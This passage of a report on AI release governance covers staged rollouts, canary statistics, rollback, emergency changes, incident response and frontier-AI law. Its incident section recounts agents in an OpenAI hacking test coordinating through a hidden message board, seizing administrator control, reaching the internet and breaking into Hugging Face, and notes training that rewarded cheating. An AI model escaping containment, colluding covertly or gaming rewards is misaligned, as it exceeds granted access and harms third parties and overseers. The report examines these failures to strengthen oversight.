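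The people who trained Heron should not be able to change it in production. They may still need to inspect it when something goes wrong, and Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* uses read-only access for data scientists as an example of a suitable rule. Registry administrators are harder to restrict, because anyone who can rewrite the approval policy can approve anything. Policy changes should therefore also require two people, and the log should be stored where neither can edit it.

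### Prompts, filters and serving software

An approval that covers only the weights leaves much of Heron's behaviour uncontrolled. Its system prompt (the standing instructions) affects every answer, and an employee can rewrite it in a minute, whereas training a new model takes months. Its classifiers determine which requests are blocked, routing software sends each request to a server, and serving software turns the model's calculations into text.

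Elon Musk's company xAI had this problem three times in 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In February, an employee told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump without asking anyone for confirmation. At 3:15 a.m. on a Wednesday in May, another change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and video games. xAI called the change unauthorised and said that somebody had got round its code review, Newsday (2025) reported. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to publish its prompts. It also planned a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

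In July, Grok praised Hitler. In its apology, xAI blamed outdated code in an update that was active for 16 hours, and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). The company identified the lines responsible by removing parts of the instructions and watching the effect. These lines included instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, according to the explanation reproduced by Willison (2025).

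Permissions could have stopped the first two changes, but xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. A reviewer could easily have approved the lines in that update too, since neither asks for antisemitism. They needed testing on the kinds of threads Grok would reply to, including hateful ones. Musk complained on 12 July that the foundation model contained too much "garbage" for the system prompt to solve the problem. If he was right, the same instructions might have done less damage with another model, which is a reason to test and approve the model and its prompt together.

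xAI's promise to publish its prompts did not help much either. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness was missing from the published history. xAI updated that history by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically with each deployment. The same applies to a company's internal records, because auditors can't rely on a file that somebody has to remember to update.

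The software that serves a model can make its answers worse even when the model's weights and instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how this happened to Claude in August and early September 2025. The first fault at first sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

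A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third appeared in August, when engineers removed a workaround for a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely next word. They thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The harm came from removing something, whereas reviewers naturally concentrate on what a change adds.

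Anthropic normally uses benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups to catch such problems. Its evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints were confusing because each fault affected different platforms at different rates.

Averages can also hide a fault of this kind. Suppose the model fails 20 per cent of tasks on correctly configured servers and 30 per cent on the wrong servers. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises to 20.08 per cent. A standard statistical test would need about four million conversations from before the change and four million from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would take only about 300 conversations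 from each. Anthropic decided to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems.

Anthropic had similar trouble in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. In March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Later that month, an update meant to clear old reasoning once, after an hour's break, instead cleared it on every turn after the break, so Claude no longer had a record of why it was doing things. In April a new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. The same models worked normally for customers using them through Anthropic's programming interface, so testing the models alone would not have revealed the problem.

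The memory bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with the word limit, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to release riskier changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version customers get, which takes little effort and should expose faults that don't show up in a special internal version.

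Controlling changes does not help if a safeguard was missing from the start. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's contractor traffic, which came from roughly 50,000 people, lacked biological-weapons filters for eleven months. The filters had never run on that traffic, so there was no change to catch. A company therefore needs a complete list of the routes to its models as well as a record of changes.

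The head of production can approve routine changes within limits that the evaluators have tested, such as moving traffic between identical servers. A large service may adjust its routing many times a day, and an approver who had to sign each adjustment would soon stop reading them. A new prompt, a looser filter or a different type of server should go back to the approver, with the results of tests on the complete system.

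### Releasing in stages

Even a carefully tested version will receive requests that the evaluators did not anticipate. It is therefore released for real use in steps, starting where a fault can do the least harm.

Production can first copy live traffic to the new version of Heron while users continue to see only the old version's answers. This shadow test shows whether the new version crashes, how long it takes to answer and how often its filter blocks ordinary requests. It can't show how people react to the new answers, and it is poor at finding faults that develop over a long conversation, because each new user message responds to the old version's answer. If Heron can send emails, the company has to block or simulate sending during the test, or a customer's client might receive the same email twice.

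A small group of vetted users can then try Heron on real work. A hospital or a security firm will notice errors that automatic measurements would miss, and can explain why they matter. But these users know how to word a request, seldom try to misuse the model and may play down faults to keep their early access. Good results from a month with them are therefore weak evidence of how Heron will respond to a distressed teenager or a criminal.

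For the canary release, the company should randomly assign ordinary users, rather than individual requests, to the new model so that a conversation doesn't switch models halfway. It should compare them with users of the old version over the same days. This can reveal common faults, including those that appear only when people act on the answers, but not attacks by people waiting for the full release or harm that takes months to develop, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

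The company then widens access. One example in Databricks' documentation goes from 1 to 10 to 100 per cent of traffic, with a check of the results before the final step. Wider use can overload servers and reveal faults in rarely used languages. It can also turn a small fault into a large one, as Anthropic's routing change did, so the team should repeat its earlier checks at each step.

### What a canary can detect

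Suppose Heron has a fault that occurs once in 50,000 conversations. One per cent of its 10 million daily conversations is 100,000, so the canary will produce about two cases a day. The chance of at least one case in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ

The chance that at least one case occurs reaches 95 per cent after about 150,000 conversations, or a day and a half. But somebody also has to recognise the case, and if the monitors catch only one in five, the canary needs 750,000 conversations, or seven and a half days, for the same chance of detecting one.

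Detecting that a known fault has become more common takes longer. Suppose the old version had the fault at the same rate, and the team wants to know whether the new one has doubled it. Over five days, or 500,000 conversations, the team should expect 10 cases if the rate is unchanged and 20 if it has doubled. If the team chose to stop the release at 16 cases, it would stop an unchanged version by chance about 5 per cent of the time. It would catch a doubled rate about 84 per cent of the time, missing about one doubling in six.

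The test is much weaker after only one day. To keep false alarms below 5 per cent, the team would have to wait for six cases before stopping the version, and it would catch a doubling only about 21 per cent of the time. The team can check every evening, but if it applies a new 5 per cent test each time, its chance of stopping an unchanged version at some point over the five days rises to about 8 per cent. That is probably acceptable, since a false alarm usually causes a delay of only a few days.

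A full release would reveal the fault sooner, because Heron would have 500,000 conversations in 72 minutes, but the canary limits the harm while people investigate. If they take a day to understand the problem and roll back, the doubled fault occurs about 400 times in a full release and four times in the canary.

| The fault occurs once in | Cases in a full release | Time for a 95% chance of one case at 1% of traffic |
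|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations | 10,000 a day | 43 minutes |
| 50,000 conversations | 200 a day | A day and a half |
| 1 million conversations | 10 a day | 30 days |
| 100 million conversations | One every ten days | About eight years |

Heron's approval allows a thirty-day canary release. Even if the team sees no case of a fault in that time, the fault could still occur about ten times a day after the full release, because a clean canary, like a clean test result, can't rule out a rare fault. That rate may be tolerable for confusing answers, but not for successful attacks on hospitals.

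The canary is the wrong way to test for the rarest and most severe harms. If Heron gave useful help with a pathogen once in 100 million conversations, the company would probably wait years to see a case, and that case would itself be the disaster. Such requests also don't arrive at random. One determined person might make 500 attempts in an evening, perhaps after the canary has ended, and the consequences might appear months later somewhere the company doesn't monitor. Evaluators can make thousands of deliberate attempts before release without anyone getting hurt. The model therefore has to meet the criteria for severe risks before any member of the public uses it.

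### Stop rules and rollback

The team should write its stop rules, as well as its release criteria, before any results arrive. Heron's approver accepted at most 14 successful requests for help with attacks, so a fifteenth should stop the release, even if it comes on the last day. The release should also stop if data from the filter doesn't arrive, because a broken monitor would produce an empty list of alerts, just as a faultless model would.

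As with a training run, one person on duty should be able to stop the release, but only the approver should be able to resume it.

Rolling back quickly requires keeping the old version ready in production, with enough servers to run it and with its own prompt and filter. Putting the old weights behind the new prompt would create a combination nobody had tested. In Amazon's registry, if a team uses Amazon's templates, withdrawing a version's approval automatically deploys the latest version that is still approved. This is fast, but someone should first check that the older version is fit to use. If the company withdrew Heron because of a fault in a filter that both versions share, rolling back would not fix the fault.

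The Grok incident in July suggests how delay can add to the damage from a faulty update. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) puts the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. If it was active for 16 hours, it ran until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI had noticed the bad answers that morning, so part of the damage came after the company knew about the problem.

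A company that serves its models through partners must be able to fix them on those partners' platforms too. Anthropic began deploying its routing fix on 4 September 2025 and finished on its own platforms and Google's on 16 September. It had not finished on Amazon's when it published its account of the incident. Some effects of a model also remain after a rollback, such as the advice people had followed before OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, or an email that an agent has already sent.

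### Emergency changes

Suppose somebody publishes a way around Heron's filter on a Saturday night. A full review would take days, and thousands of people could copy the method before Monday. Staff should first roll back to the previous version or switch off the affected function, since neither gives users anything new. If the previous version has the same weakness and hospitals depend on the function, staff may have to deploy a change that the evaluators haven't fully tested.

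Deployment systems usually include an emergency override. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes one, named after the glass over a fire alarm, that deploys an image the system would otherwise block. An engineer adds one label to the deployment file, and the system automatically records the event in an audit log. The log can trigger an alert if someone sets one up. The company also has to limit who can edit deployment files, or an engineer could use the override just to avoid waiting for approval.

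A fast path for Heron might require two people on duty, one of whom didn't write the change, and an hour of automated tests. Only changes that tighten a safeguard or repair a serious fault should qualify. Even tightening can do harm, since a filter that blocks every mention of a poison may also block a nurse treating a poisoned child. Permission should therefore expire after 72 hours, by which time the evaluators should have tested the change properly. If they haven't finished, the affected function should be turned off, because restoring Saturday's filter would let the published attack work again.

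xAI made a quick repair of this kind in July 2025, soon after it released Grok 4. When users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes found the meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the instructions and published the new text, to which Willison (2025) linked. Publishing the change was sensible because it let outsiders see exactly what xAI had altered. A line that corrects two answers may still change thousands of others, as Anthropic's word limit did, so an urgent prompt change needs the same broad tests afterwards as any other.

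Someone who had no part in the emergency should carry out the review and ask whether it was a real emergency. The company should also count how often staff use the fast path. If a third of all changes go through it, the ordinary review is probably too slow, or staff have got used to avoiding it. But the reviewer shouldn't punish an honest false alarm, because an engineer who sees a problem the next Saturday might then wait until Monday to fix it.

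## Feeding monitoring and incident reports back into earlier decisions

An emergency repair may protect Heron's users, but it doesn't change the test that missed the fault, and sign-off still depends on that test's result. Unless someone reports the fault to the evaluators, Heron's successor could pass the same test with the same fault.

### Signals and who receives them

Fault reports can come from inside or outside the company, and each kind needs a recipient who knows how to handle it.

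| Signal | First recipient | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alert | Production staff on call, with a copy to evaluation | Anything that nobody thought to monitor |
| User complaint | Support staff in production, who pass a sample to evaluation | Faults that users enjoy or can't see |
| Report by an employee | A named person outside the employee's chain of command | Problems that staff are afraid to raise |
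| Outside researcher's finding | The security team, while evaluation tries to repeat it | Faults in models that outsiders can't use |
| Call from a journalist, a regulator or an injured company | Press officers or lawyers, who tell the incident lead within an hour | Harm that nobody outside has noticed |

The research team should hear about any fault that may come from training, and the approver should hear about any incident that affects a condition of the sign-off. The auditors can read the full incident register later. Calls from outside the organisation are the easiest to lose, because a press officer may draft a reply before telling an engineer.

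Real automated alerts are also easy to lose, because false ones can far outnumber them. Heron's agents might run a million sessions a day, ten of which involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of those, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, would produce nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 168 hours a day. A slower second monitor that dismisses 99 per cent of the false alerts and keeps 90 per cent of the real ones would leave people with about 18 to check, of which about eight would be real.

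The system that OpenAI described in August 2026 works on this principle. Detectors that use little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power, and the system pages staff if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Each stage also discards some real cases (two of the ten in Heron's example), so the company still needs the other channels.

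### Who decides how serious an incident is

The production team should make the first judgement about an incident because it is on call at all hours and knows the system, but it shouldn't make the final one. Production staff usually have targets for keeping the service running, and one of their own changes may have caused the incident. They are also used to faults that make a service slow or unavailable, and their monitoring may show nothing wrong when a model helps a criminal.

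One workable rule is that anyone can raise an incident's severity immediately, but only someone outside production can lower it, with a written reason. An on-call safety officer who doesn't report to the head of the product could do this. An outsider will know less about the system and take longer, but this does little harm if the team can contain the problem while it waits, because the team needs approval only to lower the severity.

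An incident's severity rating should depend on what could have happened as well as what did. If stopping a test for a day costs £50,000 and letting a model escape would cost £20 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape exceeds one in 400, so staff who wait until an escape seems likely will stop far too late.

### From a report to a new approval

Suppose a security researcher emails the company during Heron's thirty-day canary release. She got useful help with a cyberattack in eight out of ten attempts by splitting the request into five innocent-looking messages. Nobody has reported any harm, but anyone could copy the method, so the safety officer rates the incident high severity.

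The production team saves the logs that investigators will need, then switches off the affected function to contain the incident. Somebody then repeats the researcher's attempts to check that they no longer work. The investigators find that the filter examines one message at a time. They also find in the sign-off record that two reviewers dissented and asked for more tests of this kind of attack. The cause is therefore partly a weak filter and partly the decision to release Heron without those tests.

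A filter that examines whole conversations would correct the fault, but the earlier stages also have to change. The evaluators add several hundred attacks, each spread over many messages, to their tests, and the release criteria set a separate limit for these attacks. To confirm that the new test works, the evaluators run it on the old filter, which should fail.

The approver also has to reconsider the risk. The approver originally accepted about nine successful requests for help with attacks in thirty days, possibly 14, out of roughly 300 attempts. If a tenth of those attempts used the new method, about 32 of the 300 would succeed. The approver might still accept that number, but it needs a new approval.

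### OpenAI's response plan

OpenAI summarises its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its Frontier Governance Framework. It says it may learn of a potential incident through automated monitoring, an employee, users' support tickets and reporting forms, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on or off its platform. The plan sets out how to decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the problem and determine its root cause, scope and impact. The company then works on longer-term solutions and checks whether the law requires it to tell anyone.

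The plan defines incidents more broadly than the law does, so staff can respond before anyone has settled a legal question. But the summary doesn't identify who sets an incident's severity, and it includes a retrospective, which records lessons and unfinished work, only "if needed". Teams under pressure will often decide they don't need one, so a better rule would require one after every serious incident and every near miss that could have been serious.

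An incident can also lead OpenAI to revisit its published assessment of a model. For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, the company promises to reassess the risks and update the model report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting those risks. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or connections to other systems, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

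OpenAI's six-monthly check on reports for its most capable models is a weak backstop to these triggers, because the company can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one. In Heron's case, the researcher's email changed only what the company knew about the model. The update would therefore depend on somebody recognising the email as a serious incident.

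### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in this evaluation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

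Even without that monitoring, staff had several warnings. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an internal team saw an agent in late May using an improvised message board, which let agents that should have worked separately exchange information. The team also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using such a board and moving through the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

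On 5 July responders investigated the failure of a shared software service and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline that day, and colleagues rebuilt it with tighter controls. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

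The decision on 27 June is understandable, because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity and an alert can look like a sign that the test is working. For the same reason, judgement on the night is a poor safeguard. The test plan should state beforehand which actions are part of the exercise and which ones end it. Communication between agents that are supposed to be separate should end the test.

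The repair in early July failed for another reason. Responders had fixed the software but had not changed what the model had learned. Some agents had been trained while the message board existed, and they found a new way to build one after the service came back. An incident that starts in training has to go back to the research team, even if someone in security notices it first.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. It connected the intrusion to its models only on 20 July, after a new alert the day before. Responders then stopped the tests and cut off the shared service. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the main model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down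 one more version.

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and added dated updates to the same page. The first version described the main model as "pre-release", but a week later the company said it was a research prototype never intended for release. Early accounts of an incident often contain such errors, so it is better to publish one and correct it visibly than to stay silent for a long time.

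OpenAI's documents differ in how they judge the missed warnings. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, changes "could" to "should" and admits weaknesses in how the company escalated warnings. Security specialists had reason to see the case as an incident response failure, as IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) does in its title. They also thought the report left open what standards, controls and governance the industry should adopt.

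#### What the investigation changed

The investigators traced part of the behaviour to the test itself. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some used riskier methods the longer they worked. A training run that contributed to the main model had also rewarded complex cheating.

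OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also created an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks the infrastructure around a hacking task. With ChatGPT's production instructions and software, that rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for customers, but it also shows how much of the safety came from protections the research model didn't have.

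OpenAI's August measures included the two-week pause in training and the hold on its largest planned run. It also began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The 20 per cent overhead applies only to monitored work, so a company that monitored half of its model use would add about 10 per cent to the total.

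Under the 30-minute pause rule for unexplained alerts, on-call staff would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as a requirement, but OpenAI describes it as "expected", which leaves engineers more room to wait.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably a little optimistic, since the company made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The alert on 27 June reached people two weeks before the break-in, so an earlier alert alone wouldn't have been enough, and the rule on pausing may be the more valuable change.

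OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misaligned models to its response plan, because agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual safety or security categories. The procedure will define which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will specify which teams must respond and who can pause the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Including attempts is sensible, because evaluators can learn almost as much from a failed escape as from a successful one.

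It is uncertain how much of this came from the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber ability came at about the same time, and either the incident or the finding could have justified a pause. Either could also have justified the decision to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, for which the August announcement gave no date.

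In September, after the August repairs, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models until October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The recurrence counts against those repairs, though the company stopped much more readily than it had in June.

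Before restarting, OpenAI moved this work to offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. A planned attack is a much better way to discover such weaknesses than another company's public announcement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November monitoring covered all internal use of models with tools.

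Most of the evidence about the missed warnings and the reforms comes from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI. METR (2026), whose investigators took no payment from OpenAI, did not review OpenAI's investigation process or planned repairs. An auditor could fill this gap by checking whether staff pause unexplained alerts after half an hour.

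### Learning from other companies' incidents

Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents during hacking tests, all of which SecurityWeek traces to work with the same testing firm, Irregular. A fault that one customer finds in a supplier's test environment may therefore also exist in the environments the supplier provides to other customers. Each company should ask its suppliers to tell every customer about such faults, and check its own systems whenever a competitor reports an incident.

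METR wants companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would like outside researchers to lead those investigations, or at least review them. Investigators would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. This is useful because finding and closing an open network connection leaves the motive in place. Investigating motives is also much slower than finding the connection, so companies would have to reserve it for a few incidents.

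### Reports from staff

Employees often notice a problem before any monitor does, as the team at OpenAI did in May. They need a way to report it to someone who can act, even without proof. An evaluator who has seen Heron do something odd twice shouldn't have to establish the cause before telling anyone.

Staff would naturally report a problem to their manager, but the report may be about the manager. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy with or without giving their names. If a report concerns the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member will receive it. Anthropic also promises to investigate every report promptly, document what it finds and protect the people who make reports from retaliation.

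Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board include reports the company couldn't substantiate. This is useful because five unproven complaints about the same team may deserve more attention than one proven complaint about a late form. Anthropic may also tell the public about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, though it doesn't promise to.

The policy has two gaps. It doesn't guarantee that a complaint about the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports jointly with the officer, will go to someone on the board. Its reporting channel also covers only breaches of the policy, but a model may be worrying without breaching any rule. A broader channel would accept any safety concern and let the recipient work out which rule, if any, applies.

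Protection from retaliation is hard to verify from outside, because a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal or a poor appraisal. A partial remedy is for a board member to review any dismissal, demotion or pay cut that affects someone who made a report in the previous two years, and to check whether the company treated other people the same way for the same conduct. Such a review would help both sides in a case like OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October, since an independent finding could reassure colleagues if the company had acted properly.

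Anonymous reporting helps, but in a team of six the details of a report may reveal who wrote it. Investigators also can't ask an anonymous author for more information unless the reporting system lets them exchange messages. Former staff may speak more freely if their contracts allow it. Anthropic promises that non-disparagement clauses, which bar people from criticising the company, will not prevent current or former staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses exist.

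### Signs that the loop has broken

Time to containment is the most common measure of a response, and it depends heavily on when the clock starts. OpenAI's responders cut off the shared service on 20 July. The same incident then gives very different results:

| Clock starts with | Time until 20 July |
|---|---|
| The internal team's observation, about 26 May | 55 days |
| The alert on 27 June | 23 days |
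| The alert on 19 July | 1 day |

A company that measures its response time from when an incident file is opened will usually get the most flattering figure. Auditors should measure from the first signal that reached any employee until the last copy of the faulty version is off. The time between the first signal and the moment a named person takes charge is worth recording separately, because if it accounts for most of the delay, a faster shutdown system won't help much. OpenAI can now stop research jobs within 35 seconds, but the delay on 27 June came from a decision not to stop.

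Drills make it easy to find alerts that nobody owns. The production team can send 20 harmless test alerts a year, at odd hours and through different channels, and count how many get an owner within 30 minutes. Even if all 20 do, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

Another useful measure is the share of incidents that led to a new test. If Heron's company closes 40 incidents in a year and adds tests after 12 of them, the share is 30 per cent. The company shouldn't aim for 100 per cent, because some incidents, such as a cut cable, have nothing to do with the model, but it should record in each of the other 28 files why no test was necessary. A test should count only if the faulty version fails it. Otherwise, teams could raise the figure by adding easy tests. The company should also count repeat incidents, since a second escape by the same route suggests that it closed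 the first file too early.

Auditors can check whether people are downgrading incidents by comparing each incident's first severity rating with its final one. Some reductions are justified, because early information is often alarming and incomplete. But if the production team asks for 30 reductions and the safety officer grants all of them, the officer isn't much of a check. Auditors can also ask reviewers who don't know the final ratings to rate a sample of old incidents, then see whether their ratings are higher.

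Near misses that nobody records are harder to count, but a method biologists use to estimate animal populations can give a rough number if two channels work separately. Suppose monitors find 30 near misses in a year, staff report 20, and 12 appear on both lists. Staff therefore reported 40 per cent of the near misses that monitors found. If they reported the same share of all near misses, the total is about 50. The two lists contain 38 different cases, so monitors and staff both missed about 12. The real number is probably higher, because obvious near misses are likely to appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither.

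A fall in reported near misses may mean that the model has become safer, or that staff have stopped reporting because earlier reports led to no action. Anyone whose bonus depends on a low number has a reason to want fewer reports, so the company should reward reporting and have people who don't run the product count the reports.

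## What the law requires and what outside assessments find

As of December 2026, the law mostly requires large AI developers to describe their controls, follow those descriptions and report serious harm quickly. No law specifies who may downgrade an incident or how a company should count near misses. Outside assessors mostly read the same descriptions of controls, so neither legal compliance nor a good grade guarantees that anyone at the company could stop a release.

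### Rules for frontier developers

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety and security chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the duties in detail.

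Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the list, so it must show in another way that it meets the same legal duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that when a company follows the Code, the Commission focuses on checking its adherence.

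California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

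| Subject | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding | Binding | Not yet in force |
| Framework | Full text to the AI Office; a public summary where risk requires it | Published, with limited redactions | As in California |
| Report on each model | To the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Published by the day of release | As in California |
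| Outside evaluation | Expected, unless the company can justify an exception | The company describes what it does | As in California |
| Responsibility for risk | Divided among the board, executives, operational teams and assurance staff | The company describes its governance | As in California |
| Assurance to the board | Internal, and external "as appropriate" | No specific duty | No specific duty |
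| Internal use | Part of the risk assessment | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months | As in California |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Separate EU law protects them; the Code adds examples of good practice | Legal protection and an anonymous internal channel | No provision in this act |
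| Official approval before release | None | None | None |

Neither state sets a safety standard that a model must meet. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the bill only requires developers to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's act lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. Heron's developer could probably comply with a framework under which the chief executive decides alone after reading a one-page summary.

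Once a large developer has published a framework, however, both states can fine it for not following it. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The AI Act allows much larger fines for general-purpose models, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Any such fine gives a company's lawyers a reason to write "we may consider" instead of "we will", because the company is less likely to violate a vague commitment.

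A company that signs the Code must define measurable levels of risk in advance, allow a safety margin for errors in its tests, and proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The company writes and applies these criteria itself, but it must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. At least once a year, it must assess whether it has kept to its framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them.

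The report on each model must explain how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples from the 400 attacks on Heron's filter would have only about a 14 per cent chance of including one of the 12 failures, so they would mainly show officials what the test was like. The AI Office can ask for more, but if it has agreed to a late report, it may receive most of the evidence after the model's public release.

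The Code comes closest to requiring separate roles in its rules on responsibility. It distinguishes between overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and assuring the board that the arrangements work, which is close to the three lines model. The Commission will presume that a large company complies if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development, and an internal audit team or its equivalent supports whoever reports to the board. In July, OpenAI created a post for an executive in charge of both research and safety. That executive wouldn't fit the description of the monitoring role, but OpenAI could still comply by giving the monitoring role to somebody else or by showing that another arrangement is suitable.

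The Code also gives outside evaluators some protection after release. A signatory must normally give enough of them free access to its most capable model on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it ordinarily may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, it had no such right and needed the company's permission to publish.

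State laws require less for internal use than they seem to. New York's new office will receive only summaries of the company's risk assessments, every three months or on another schedule it agrees to. If a model became dangerous the week after one summary, officials might not hear of it until the next.

Incident rules differ in what companies must report and how quickly. The Code gives a company two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July, almost a month after the first alert that staff dismissed.

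New York defines an incident much more narrowly. It generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident can also be a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody and began in a hacking test, might not qualify.

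### The Illinois audit

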